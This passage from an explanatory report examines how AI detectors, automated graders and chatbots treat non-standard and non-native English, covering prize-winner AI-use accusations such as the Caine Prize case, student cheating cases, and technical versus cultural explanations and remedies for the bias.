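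The idea that language models overuse "delve" because of African raters therefore remains a conjecture. Researchers could test part of it by asking raters in Lagos, Nairobi, London and Chicago to choose between the same pairs of texts. Only OpenAI's records could show who rated the original answers.

### Sounding familiar without understanding

Even if the theory is right, ChatGPT could sound like formal Nigerian English to some readers and still serve Nigerians worse. Raters choose between answers a model has already written, so they can make "delve" more common but can't reward "kindly" or "Respected Sir" if neither answer contains it. The model would then write mostly standard American English with a few words favoured elsewhere.

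Their choices also mainly affect how a model writes, and a model can use words that Nigerians favour without getting better at interpreting Nigerians' requests. In the guessing game, the fine-tuned models still did worse with Nigerian players than with American ones. When native speakers rated ChatGPT's replies, Nigerians found them slightly more natural than Americans and Britons did, but also saw more stereotyping.

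Any resemblance would also be limited to formal prose, so it would be little help to someone in Lagos who types a question in everyday Nigerian English. It could even harm people who write formally, if readers associate such words with ChatGPT and suspect these writers of using it.

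## Accusations of AI use against writers and students

Some writers say they have lost work, prizes or their reputation because of such suspicion. Their cases show how an accusation starts and what happens to the person accused. They can't show how common false accusations are, or whether African and non-native writers are disproportionately affected. In most of these cases, it is also uncertain whether the accusation is true.

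### The Caine Prize

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a 37-year-old Zimbabwean, won the Caine Prize for African Writing on 6 October 2026 (Brittle Paper, *Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza on Weathering the AI Controversy*, 2026). His winning story, "The Blue Fighter", follows a father who quits his job and spends the family's money on exotic fish while Zimbabwe's economy collapses. In the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026), Kundizeza said the idea came from a poem by the South African writer Vangile Gantsho about her father's fish tanks. He also drew on memories of his own father, an accountant who gave up his job to grow tomatoes.

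Five days after the win, The Atlantic published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara headlined "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". Mutsaka (2026) reported in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that Pangram had labelled all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Vara had also run the previous winning stories and a 2021 story by Kundizeza through Pangram, which labelled them all as human-written. Vara told the BBC that the 2021 story was so different in tone that someone else might have written it. The many metaphors in "The Blue Fighter" also raised suspicion, as did contrasts such as "Not with anger, but with the quiet resignation of someone", which Vara considers typical of chatbots.

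Vara also called the story "bad", as quoted in allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It* (2026). That is weak evidence of AI use, since people write bad fiction too, and the prize's judges evidently disagreed that the story was bad. Readers also disagreed about how the prose sounded. Nhlandla Duba, a Zimbabwean linguist who researches English literature, said "That story sounds human", as quoted in ABC News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026).

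Kundizeza denied using AI and replied that writers can change their style, or improve, in five years. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, complained that the allegation reached her on a Friday and the article came out that Sunday. Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026) reports that she told The Atlantic she wanted proof "that does not come from a machine".

The prize opened a review on the day the article appeared. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, the magazine that had first published the story. An independent forensic investigator examined the metadata, such as dates and times, saved with Kundizeza's drafts. The drafts were four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The work began in April 2025 and ended that June, after considerable correspondence with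 the poet. On 11 November 2026, the trustees announced that they had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood.

Kundizeza was relieved, but he told NPR that some people were still "holding on to that Pangram" and that, for them, a shadow would always remain over his work (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026).

### The prize's new rules

For the 2027 Caine Prize, publishers must declare any use of AI in the stories they submit, and shortlisted writers must make their own declaration. Judges will get guidance on raising concerns, and the prize will publish its procedure for investigating them. *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools, reports that the prize excludes stories translated by AI and AI-generated text, even if the writer has edited or rewritten that text. It also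 reports that writers may use grammar and spelling tools and must consent before anyone puts their story through a detector.

Allowing grammar tools helps writers who can't afford an editor, but some of these tools now include generative AI, so a writer could follow the rules and still be flagged. The ban on AI translation may affect someone who drafts in Shona or Yoruba more than someone who has always written in English.

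### The arguments about race

Wakatama told NPR that anyone who denies there is bias is lying, adding "I'm not afraid to come out and say it is racism". She regards the accusations as a new form of the publishing world's old habit of policing Black writers' "humanity and intelligence". She told the BBC that she objected to Black writers becoming the "testing ground" for software that was still "rough and ready".

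Her charge is strongest against the people who choose whose work to check. If journalists checked ten times as many African stories as American ones, they would falsely accuse about ten times as many African writers, even if the detector were equally accurate for both. NPR points out that all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite. But the Caine Prize accepts only African writers, so checking its winner always means checking an African writer. Nobody appears to have counted how often different groups of authors have their work scanned, and without that count it is impossible to say how much of the pattern comes from prejudice.

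The Atlantic's best reply is that Vara also tested earlier winners. The magazine told NPR that Pangram had scored all 25 previous winning stories as 100% human and this one as almost 100% AI. If the detector simply misclassified African writers' English as AI-generated, it should have flagged some of the others. Detectors have hardly been tested on established African varieties of English, so even 25 stories are useful evidence.

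Twenty-five stories are too few to show that errors are rare, though. If Pangram wrongly flagged one in every 20 stories of this kind, it would have about a 28% chance of clearing all 25 (0.95 to the power of 25). The evidence for a much lower error rate comes from larger tests on other kinds of writing, such as admissions essays. Vara also cited a recent paper from the Free University of Brussels. It found no cases in which Pangram or two other tools wrongly flagged English by non-native speakers, but recommended treating a flag only as a reason to investigate further.

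Tuhin Chakrabarty, a scientist who studies generative AI's impact on literature, argues in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?* (2026) that a racist detector would flag "most if not all African books as AI". He therefore looked for books by other Zimbabwean authors to compare, starting with NoViolet Bulawayo's first novel, whose style seemed to him nothing like a chatbot's. He adds that holding people of colour to lower standards can also be racist, so exempting them from scrutiny would not be kind.

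Comparing a writer with others from the same country makes sense because it separates the effect of that country's English from other explanations. But a detector can be biased without flagging most African books. If it wrongly flagged 2% of stories by Zimbabweans and 0.1% of those by Americans, Zimbabweans would be 20 times as likely to face a false accusation, yet a handful of novels would probably all pass. Well-known novels have also been professionally edited, unlike many stories in small magazines.

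Chakrabarty's evidence about Kundizeza himself is more relevant to this case. Pangram labelled two of his stories from 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT, as fully human. It labelled "The Blue Fighter" and a guest post, both from 2025, as AI. His nationality or a lifelong way of writing is therefore unlikely to explain the AI labels. He may have begun to use AI, or he may have developed a style that Pangram mislabels. The second AI label adds less evidence than it seems to, because if Pangram mislabelled his style in one text, it would probably do so in the other.

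Chakrabarty also speculated that Kundizeza might have edited the story with Grammarly, a writing assistant that now includes generative AI. A writer who did this could honestly claim a story as his own, even if a detector correctly picked up the software's influence on the wording.

### Why the case stays unresolved

The review's findings make it less likely that a chatbot wrote "The Blue Fighter". Kundizeza's files dated from more than a year before the accusation, so he probably didn't invent a history for the story after Vara's article appeared. But file dates and editing times show when somebody worked on a document, and a person can spend many hours revising text from a chatbot. The published findings give the number and timing of the drafts but don't describe how the wording changed between them, which would be more informative. The prize's organizers also had a reputation to protect,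 although they brought in an outside investigator.

Pangram's score isn't conclusive either. An error rate describes performance over many texts, and no one can tell from the score alone whether a particular story is one of the errors. Emily Bender's *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026) discusses what a claim of accuracy means for a single text. The score can also depend on how much text the detector analyzes. The American writer Freddie deBoer reports in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that Pangram scored a 300-word passage on its own as 100% AI, but the whole essay containing it as 100% human.

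Only a large set of stories of known authorship could show whether detectors are biased. Kundizeza's case could not, even if it were certain whether he used a chatbot. If he wrote every word, Pangram made one mistake, which is compatible with a very low error rate for everyone. If he used a chatbot, Pangram's result was correct in his case, but it could still be wrong more often for Zimbabweans than for Americans.

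### Two other prizes

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize had faced a similar dispute in May 2026, when the writer and researcher Nabeel S Qureshi pointed to language typical of ChatGPT in "The Serpent in the Grove", by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, according to Scroll.in. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, does not use AI detectors. Its director-general explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (Farook, 2026) that entries are unpublished, so giving them to a detector would raise concerns about consent and ownership.

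The Foundation interviewed all its regional winners and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) then announced that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used". This is a stronger conclusion than the Caine Prize's "no evidence", although it rests on the same kinds of material. Nazir later won the overall prize, and the judges' chair called the story "original, poetic and deeply moving" in the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*. The Foundation later delayed opening the 2027 competition until January to strengthen its safeguards (The Lagos Review, *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns*, 2026).

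With more than 7,800 entries, even a 0.1% false positive rate could have produced about eight false flags, so disqualifying entrants by score alone would probably punish someone innocent every year.

The Goncourt organisers dropped a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien from their longlist over AI allegations. The novel is in French, so the case provides no evidence about English, but it has added to the dispute about race. Brittle Paper reported accusations of double standards after the winner, Philippe Jaenada, admitted the day after his win that he had used AI.

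### When formal English looks suspicious

Most people who suspect that AI wrote a text judge by how it reads. In April 2024, Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, posted on X that an unsolicited email proposing a project contained the word "delve". He took this as a sign that ChatGPT had written the email. Many people, including Nigerians, replied that the word was ordinary in their English.

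*Watch your words*, a column in the Pakistani newspaper The News, describes the dispute without naming Graham. In its account, he argued that language should be simple and close to everyday use. People from countries where English is a second language replied that they had learned it from books and films and naturally used the words they found there.

Graham had some grounds for suspicion, since GPT-3.5 used "delves" far more than human writers did. But the word's frequency in ChatGPT's output isn't enough to establish how likely ChatGPT is to have written a particular email. That also depends on how often the sender's community uses "delve", which is uncertain for Nigeria, and on how many people write such emails without AI. As newer models stop using the word, filtering for it would also become less useful, because the filter would catch fewer AI-written emails while rejecting just as many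 written by people.

Olang', the Kenyan writer whose proposal came back with a request for "a more human touch", argues that the balanced sentences, elaborate vocabulary and neat conclusions people now associate with ChatGPT are what Kenyan schools taught him to produce. His essay's full title continues "ChatGPT Writes Like Me". He traces this style to the formal English of the British Empire, which Kenya's schools kept after independence, and says language models learned from the same kind of formal text.

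The essay explains convincingly how an honest writer could come to write like a chatbot, but its account of where ChatGPT's style came from is less convincing. Kenyan compositions and chatbots could both have got their style from older formal English, without Kenyan writing having had much influence on the model. The origin of the style makes little difference, though, to a writer suspected of using AI.

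The same complaint comes up in the case of the Nigerian writer Jerry Falade. Pan African Review's *AI Learned From Human Writers* objects that writers can lose their reputations because someone finds their sentences "too polished to be human". Falade's crime novel reportedly drew an offer of more than $2 million before his agents withdrew the book, saying they could no longer authenticate how it had developed. Falade denies using AI and says racial bias shaped the response. The agents cited a lack of evidence about how he wrote the book, so the case doesn't show that he lost the deal only because his prose was polished.

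Unfamiliar English can attract suspicion too. Friday Things' *The Problem With the Latest AI Literary Scandal Isn’t Actually the AI* argues that critics of Nazir's story mixed genuine signs of AI with phrases and ideas they didn't know. A reader in London may be unable to tell a chatbot's empty metaphor from a Trinidadian expression. Such readers could judge better by asking someone who knows Trinidadian English.

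### Students accused of cheating

Accusations against students usually get less publicity. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reports that Taylor Hahn, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University, noticed that Turnitin's detector was flagging international students in particular. When it rated one student's paper as more than 90% AI-written, the student immediately showed Hahn drafts and highlighted reading material. Turnitin also flagged most of another student's paper, although Hahn had helped that student with an outline and drafts.

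This is one lecturer's experience with a detector in its first months. However, these two accusations are easier to assess than those against the prizewinners, because Hahn had seen evidence of the work himself. A lecturer with several hundred students would have had little evidence other than the detector's score.

In February 2025, a French student on Yale's executive MBA programme sued the university in US federal court. Yale had suspended him for a year after accusing him of using AI in a final exam. According to his complaint, his answers aroused suspicion because they were long and polished, and GPTZero then flagged them. He denied using AI and alleged that Yale had discriminated against him as a non-native English speaker.

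The complaint gives only the student's side. According to it, Yale suspended him for not being forthcoming with the committee investigating him. A court could therefore uphold the suspension without deciding whether GPTZero was right, so even a ruling against him may provide little evidence about how well detectors work.

*A Sociolinguistic Approach to AI Detectors* cites a 2024 report by the charity Common Sense Media, in which Black teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to say that their writing had been flagged as AI at school. This suggests unequal suspicion, but the data is self-reported and concerns race rather than first language. It also matters whether the suspicion comes from software or teachers, because a school can replace biased software more easily than it can change how teachers read.

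### Universities that gave up detectors

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of about 1%. Vanderbilt calculated that, even at that rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin didn't explain how the detector reached its results, and cited evidence of bias against non-native writers. The University of Cape Town stopped using AI detectors in October 2025, partly because it considered them unreliable and feared they would damage trust between students and staff.

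The evidence of bias that influenced early decisions came from older, less accurate detectors. But a student who is given only a percentage still has no way to contest it, however accurate the detector is on average. NPR reports that the Authors Guild, which represents professional writers in the United States, warns against accusing a writer on a detector's evidence alone.

Teachers can still suspect students of using AI after a detector is switched off. They may judge by vocabulary or by how much a student's English has improved, and there is no good evidence that this is fairer to non-native writers than using a detector. A student who has worked hard on her English for a year might well look like someone who has started using ChatGPT.

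### What drafts and interviews can prove

Drafts are most persuasive as evidence of authorship when they show the writer's decisions. For example, a student's first draft might put her argument in the wrong order, the second might move a paragraph, and the third might answer a comment from her tutor. She could have produced all three with a chatbot, but she would have had to plan the deception in advance. A single clean draft is weaker evidence because anyone can save a chatbot's answer as a draft.

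Version history, which programs such as Google Docs keep automatically, shows the order in which the text appeared, so an essay written over several evenings looks different from one pasted in all at once. However, people also paste in text they have written in another program, and someone determined to cheat can retype a chatbot's answer. Total editing time is even weaker evidence, because a file can stay open while nobody is writing.

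These records also can't show where an idea or a phrase came from. A student who reads a chatbot's answer on her phone and rewrites it in her own words will leave a normal editing history. Whether that counts as cheating depends on the university's rules.

In an interview, an author can explain why a character behaves a certain way or which sources an argument depends on. Someone who can't explain the main argument of their own essay has probably had a lot of help. But a non-native writer may read and write English much better than they speak it, especially when they're afraid of being expelled. An examiner who expects fluent answers could repeat the mistake the interview was supposed to correct. Letting the student prepare, or answer partly in writing or in their first language, would reduce that risk.

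A lack of saved drafts is weak evidence that a writer used AI. Some people write on paper or overwrite their only file, and until recently few had any reason to keep old versions. Universities and prize organizers can reduce this problem by telling writers beforehand what to keep. It would be unfair to demand a complete history from someone who learned only after the accusation that they needed one.

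## Whether the bias is cultural or technical

When a detector flags a learner's essay, a grader marks it down or a chatbot deletes "kindly", the system might be making a mistake that better engineering would remove, or it might be doing what its developers trained it to do. Reducing the harm requires knowing which, because extra training data can correct a mistake but won't help if the system is accurately reproducing a prejudice.

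### Two accounts with different predictions

On the *technical account*, the bias is a form of error. A model may have seen too little Nigerian English, a request may be unclear, or a grader may be badly calibrated and consistently score some writers too high or too low. If so, the gap between groups should shrink as developers add data and improve their models. A gap that persisted or grew as systems became more accurate would be evidence against this account.

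The *cultural account* attributes the bias to the human judgments that systems are measured against. Developers judge a grader by how closely it agrees with human raters, and a chatbot partly by how much people like its answers. If those people regard one community's English as correct, a more accurate system will reproduce their view more closely. Evidence that better engineering removed the bias while the systems were still measured against the same judgments would count against this account.

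Smith and colleagues give an example of a plainly technical failure. An Indian letter-writer declined an invitation to a seminar, and ChatGPT's reply thanked the writer for the invitation and declined it. The reply was in perfect standard English, but it mixed up who had invited whom, and readers in India and the United States would both call that a mistake. They might disagree about whether a chatbot should change "Respected Sir" to "Hello", so the cultural account fits that case better.

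The scarcity of data also has a cultural history. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a paper on language models and non-standard language, points out that universal schooling, mass literacy and the spread of standard languages produced enough uniform text for a model to learn from. But this history doesn't settle whether the bias is cultural or technical. If scarcity causes the errors, collecting more Nigerian English should help, whatever made it scarce.

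### Where the cultural argument comes from

In 1994, the American linguist Rosina Lippi-Green defined standard language ideology as "a bias toward an abstracted, idealized, homogenous spoken language", a definition that Smith and colleagues adopt. In her account, powerful institutions impose this language. It is "abstracted" because no community speaks exactly as grammar books prescribe.

The British linguists James and Lesley Milroy argued that political and economic interests drive standardisation, and that languages don't simply evolve towards a standard. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, applies their argument to the people who label data and rate answers for AI companies. Ugwuanyi cites a study in which these workers, in India, Kenya, Nigeria and other countries, felt constrained by quality rules based on Western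 norms. Hiring Nigerian raters may therefore do little for Nigerian English if the company tells them what counts as a good answer.

Smith and colleagues argue that chatbots also spread the ideology. When a chatbot always answers in standard American English, users can come to see that variety as the appropriate way to write, and people tend to trust automated systems too much. This is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the default affects speakers of other varieties. Their main evidence comes from American classrooms, where Black students feel pressure to adopt the standard.

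Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa, who study language and race, argued that listeners often hear faults in a Black or Latino speaker's English that they would not notice if a white speaker used the same words. If so, learning standard English only partly protects these speakers from bias.

The argument over "delve" may be a written example of this. After the Guardian suggested that ChatGPT had picked up the word from African workers, people treated it as a mark of Nigerian English. Ugwuanyi found that, in a large collection of online news, "delve into" was most common in Asian countries such as Malaysia and India, and that Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top countries. But the collection runs from 2010 to the present, and the phrase nearly tripled in frequency in 2023, so some of the variation between countries may reflect differences in ChatGPT use.

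Flores and Rosa's theory is harder to apply to language models, which usually have only the text. When a prompt names the writer's group, the results are mixed. Bui and colleagues found more bias when they called someone a speaker of a German dialect than when they showed the dialect itself. Unclear input can't easily explain this, because a label such as "writes in Bavarian" is clear. But changing the names on Indian job interviews to suggest a different caste or region made no significant difference to GPT-4o's scores.

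Robert Phillipson popularized the phrase *linguistic imperialism* in the 1990s. He argued that English spread because British and American institutions promoted it, not just because it was useful. This promotion kept money and authority in the hands of native speakers, whom many people assumed to be the best teachers. The companies behind the leading chatbots are also mostly American. But Phillipson wrote mainly about English displacing other languages, so his argument explains less about why one kind of English would displace another.

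### What a claim of bias has to specify

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many never explained what was wrong with the behaviour they measured. They argue that a claim of bias should state what a system does, how that is harmful, to whom and why. Thirty of the papers cited the unfair distribution of jobs or other resources as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

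By this test, "the model replaced 'kindly' with 'please'" is only an observation. It becomes a claim of bias if, for example, an Indian clerk asked only for a spelling check and the edited letter now seems curt to her manager. The same edit might help someone applying for a job in Ohio.

Blodgett and colleagues also distinguish harms of distribution, such as a lost job, from harms of representation, such as treating a group's language as defective. They think the second kind matters even if nobody loses a job. Their example is engineers who call unfamiliar ways of writing "noisy text" that needs "normalization". Engineers use "noisy text" as a technical term for text that software handles badly, but the term also classes a community's ordinary spelling as interference.

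### The case for a shared standard

One reply to the cultural argument is that strangers need a shared form of English. An engineer in Seoul and a supplier in Nairobi can't learn every local idiom before they exchange emails. A standard can be useful even if it is no fairer or more logical than the alternatives, just as drivers benefit from all keeping to the same side of the road.

This is a good reason for a chatbot to avoid obscure regional words when it doesn't know who will read the text. It is a weaker reason to remove "kindly", which Americans understand. Treating American English as the default can also cause misunderstandings. In an example from the *DialectLLM* project by Oh and colleagues, a British customer asks a shopping assistant for red pants, meaning underwear, and the assistant orders trousers because it assumes American English.

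A second reply is that some unfavourable judgements reflect real differences in clarity. Orita and colleagues draw on the *fluency principle*, a finding from speech research that people judge speakers more negatively when their language takes more effort to process. A teacher who has to read a sentence three times may be right to give it a lower mark.

But clarity partly depends on the reader. The American jurors who misunderstood a Filipino doctor's "yes" would have understood it if they had grown up in Manila. Lippi-Green argued that speakers and listeners share the work of communication, and that a prejudiced listener can refuse to do their part. The fluency principle describes how people behave but doesn't justify it. An awkward sentence may deserve a lower mark for style, but it is little evidence of how intelligent the writer is.

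Finally, many learners want standard English. People pay for courses and editors to acquire it, and a chatbot that praised their mistakes as a local variety would be patronising and useless to them. Critics are probably right if they answer that people want it partly because employers and journals punish anything else, but a student who needs a visa this year can't wait for employers to change. Still, the fact that a learner in Seoul wants to be corrected doesn't justify correcting a lawyer in Lagos who didn't ask for it.

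### Four results that test the accounts

The two accounts do best in different places, depending on whether a system's target is a fact or somebody's opinion.

Whether a person or a model wrote a text is a matter of fact, so what an AI detector is meant to predict doesn't depend on anyone's taste in English. If the bias is technical, better detectors should wrongly flag fewer non-native writers. The leading commercial detectors do have far lower error rates than the products from early 2023, with no sign of a higher rate for international applicants. This is the strongest evidence for the technical account, although the comparison isn't exact because the early and later tests covered different kinds of writers. Culture matters more when a university decides whether a student who used AI to correct her grammar has cheated.

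The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is harder to classify. Fleisig and colleagues found that when the models imitated a writer's English, GPT-4 understood the messages better but stereotyped the writers more. The technical account predicts the better understanding but not the increase in stereotyping, which shows that a more capable model won't necessarily be less biased. But the increase only weakly supports the cultural account, because it was larger for American and British writers, whose English is supposed to be privileged. An exaggerated imitation is also inaccurate, so better engineering might still fix it.

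The best evidence for the cultural account comes from models that judge people's writing. Like human raters, all six models that Orita and colleagues tested gave learners of Japanese lower scores for status as well as fluency. The more capable models matched the human pattern more closely, and the two smallest had the weakest biases, so an engineer who measured success by agreement with people would have counted some of the extra bias as progress. But six models are too few to establish a trend, and most of the models' score gaps were smaller than the human raters'.

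The models' explanations for their scores would not have revealed the problem. They were mainly about the language, and at most 11% mentioned competence.

Zhou and colleagues found that less fluent requests got lower-quality replies, and that content and mechanics mattered most. They suggest that these two reflect how clearly a request is communicated, which favours the technical account. When users asked for fiction, a richer vocabulary went with slightly worse replies, which would be surprising if the models simply gave better replies to prestigious English. The cultural account may still explain part of the result, because the rubric that defined "excellent" English and the model that scored the replies could both be biased towards standard English.

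### More varied data

One technical remedy is to train models on more kinds of English. According to a University of Birmingham announcement, Jack Grieve proposes this and argues that the social diversity of the training data matters far more than its size. The announcement doesn't report a trial of the proposal.

*Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. The researchers trained automatic graders on middle-school students' written answers to science questions. They found no bias against English learners when the training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 learners' answers, but possible problems when it included only about 200. This fits what we would expect if scarce data caused the bias, and a testing company could realistically collect 1,000 answers.

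However, the researchers defined bias as a difference between the automated graders' scores and human scores in the gap between learners and other students. If teachers had taken marks off a correct explanation of evaporation because of its grammar, a grader that did the same would have counted as unbiased. More data fixed the errors that the grader added, but could not fix any in the teachers' scores.

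Oh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on their artificial conversations in nine national varieties of English. Its accuracy at identifying the variety used in human-written texts rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. Their red pants example shows why this could be useful. But a model that recognises a user's English could also serve them worse. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell sharply when researchers told it to respond as if to a non-native speaker, and a model that worked this out for itself might react in the same way.

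Developers can also adjust a model without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports tests of six open models on real tweets and standard versions of them. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The researchers then used a method called *activation steering*:

1. They gave the model 7,000 pairs of texts and recorded the numbers that its internal layers produced for each one.
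2. They averaged the difference between the dialect and standard versions, which gave a "direction" for the dialect in each layer.
3. They identified the four layers that most affected the model's preference.
4. They added a small amount of the dialect direction to those layers while the model was running.

This shifted the models towards dialect-matching continuations about twice as much as the best alternative did. The alternatives included prompt instructions and further training. The models' standard English remained largely fluent.

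The result shows that a model's preference for standard English can be changed, which supports the technical account. But the researchers first had to decide that a model should match the user's dialect, and that was not a technical decision. Matching makes sense when a model is completing a user's own sentence, but less sense for a chatbot's replies, which some speakers of African American English have preferred in standard English.

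### Correcting scores by first language

Gayed suggests that adding points for groups the grader consistently scores low might correct the differences between first languages in the TOEFL scores, but he did not try it. He adds that researchers would first have to establish that the differences are bias. If the German speakers' essays really were better than others in the same band, the correction would be unfair to German speakers.

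Even if the bias is real, a correction can fix a group's average score and still leave individual scores wrong. Suppose a model marks down essays that reach their main point late, though human raters don't mind the delay. Some but not all essays by Korean speakers are written this way. The table shows five invented essays by Korean speakers, with a pass mark of 4.0. The model scores them half a point too low on average, so the school adds 0.5 to every Korean speaker's score.

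| Essay | Human raters | Model | Model after correction | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Yes, passes |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | No, passes but should fail |
| C | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | Yes, passes |
| D | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | No, fails but should pass |
| E | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | Yes, passes |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | |

After the correction, the average matches the human raters' average, and four of the five students pass, which is the correct number. But B has passed in place of D, an error that an audit of group figures alone would miss. Adding the same amount to every score can't fix this, because the model ranked B above D and the correction doesn't change the order of the essays within the group.

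Gayed's real results have the same problem. The model rated only some of the Korean speakers' best essays too low, so the others didn't need extra points. It also rated some of their weakest essays too high, and adding points would make those errors worse.

The correction may also be unfair between groups, since a Korean speaker and a German speaker who handed in identical essays would get different marks. Applicants would have a reason to lie about their first language. It would be better to find out which features the model wrongly penalises, such as a late main point, and train it to ignore them. Until then, a school could have a person mark every essay near the pass mark.

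### Asking before answering

If the problem is an unclear request, a chatbot could ask for the missing information. When someone writes "Landlord not giving deposit, what to do?", it could ask where they live and when they moved out. This might recover much of the quality lost to vague requests, but Zhou and colleagues tested only first replies, so their study can't show how much.

They also point out that extra rounds of correction take time and effort, which is itself a form of inequality. A chatbot would reduce this problem if it asked for clarification only when it lacked a fact it needed, rather than whenever the grammar was unusual. A native speaker who left out such a fact, like the name of a city, would then get the same question as a non-native speaker.

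A model could also translate the request into standard English before answering. This improved results on reasoning problems in African American English but did not close the gap. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects that translating people's requests erases their dialect. That objection is strongest if the translation replaces the user's own text. If the translation only helps the model understand the request, the greater danger is a mistranslation the user doesn't see. The model could reduce that risk by showing its interpretation and asking whether it is right.

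### Letting users choose a variety

The raters in Fleisig and colleagues' study disagreed about whether a chatbot should use their variety of English at all, so no single default would have pleased them all. A setting would let each person decide. For spelling, such a setting would be easy to add and unlikely to offend anyone.

Beyond spelling, letting users choose a variety of English is useful only if the model can write in it. Ugwuanyi describes an experiment by the linguist Maria Kuteeva, who asked ChatGPT for an academic abstract in Nigerian English and got an exaggerated version full of Nigerian Pidgin. A Nigerian academic who chose "Nigerian English" might therefore get text unsuitable for a Nigerian journal. Another linguist, Christian Mair, found that ChatGPT often went back to American English after being told to keep to British.

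Settings also don't solve every problem that Smith and colleagues identify. If anyone can select African American English, outsiders can use it to pose as members of the community, as Russian misinformation accounts have done. But if the settings offer only standard varieties, speakers of those varieties get a service that others don't. The researchers conclude that a general chatbot can't avoid every harm, however it behaves. The default also still matters, because many people never open the settings.

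### Letting speakers decide what counts as good

Having speakers of a variety define good output changes the target more directly than the other remedies do, so it is the natural choice if the cultural account is right. Smith and colleagues want communities to build and own their models, and want the developers of the big chatbots to give speakers a real say in design.

*DialectLLM* is a partial trial, because Oh and colleagues let native speakers decide which features suited a model's replies. The speakers caught errors that a linguistic database had not prevented, such as an Irish speaker saying "thou", and checked the local words and spellings that language models had suggested. In 98.8% of comparisons, annotators found the resulting English more natural than that of earlier methods. The trial didn't test whether users got better answers.

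It also shows how hard it is to decide who can represent a variety of English. Three people, from the Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa ethnic groups, represented all of Nigeria. They could not cover every age, class and profession, and companies are likely to consult educated speakers. Some Indians consider "Respected Sir" polite, while others consider it feudal. If a company let headmasters decide, Indian users would get a new standard that was local but still imposed from above.

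A school can check an automated grader without first settling what good Indian English is. It could ask experienced teachers in India and the United States to mark the same essays without knowing who wrote them. If the two groups agreed with each other but not with the model, the technical account would fit better, and the school could look for a more accurate model. If the two groups disagreed, a more accurate model would not settle whose marks the school should use. Blodgett and colleagues also ask whether anyone should use such a system at all, a question that purely technical remedies leave out.
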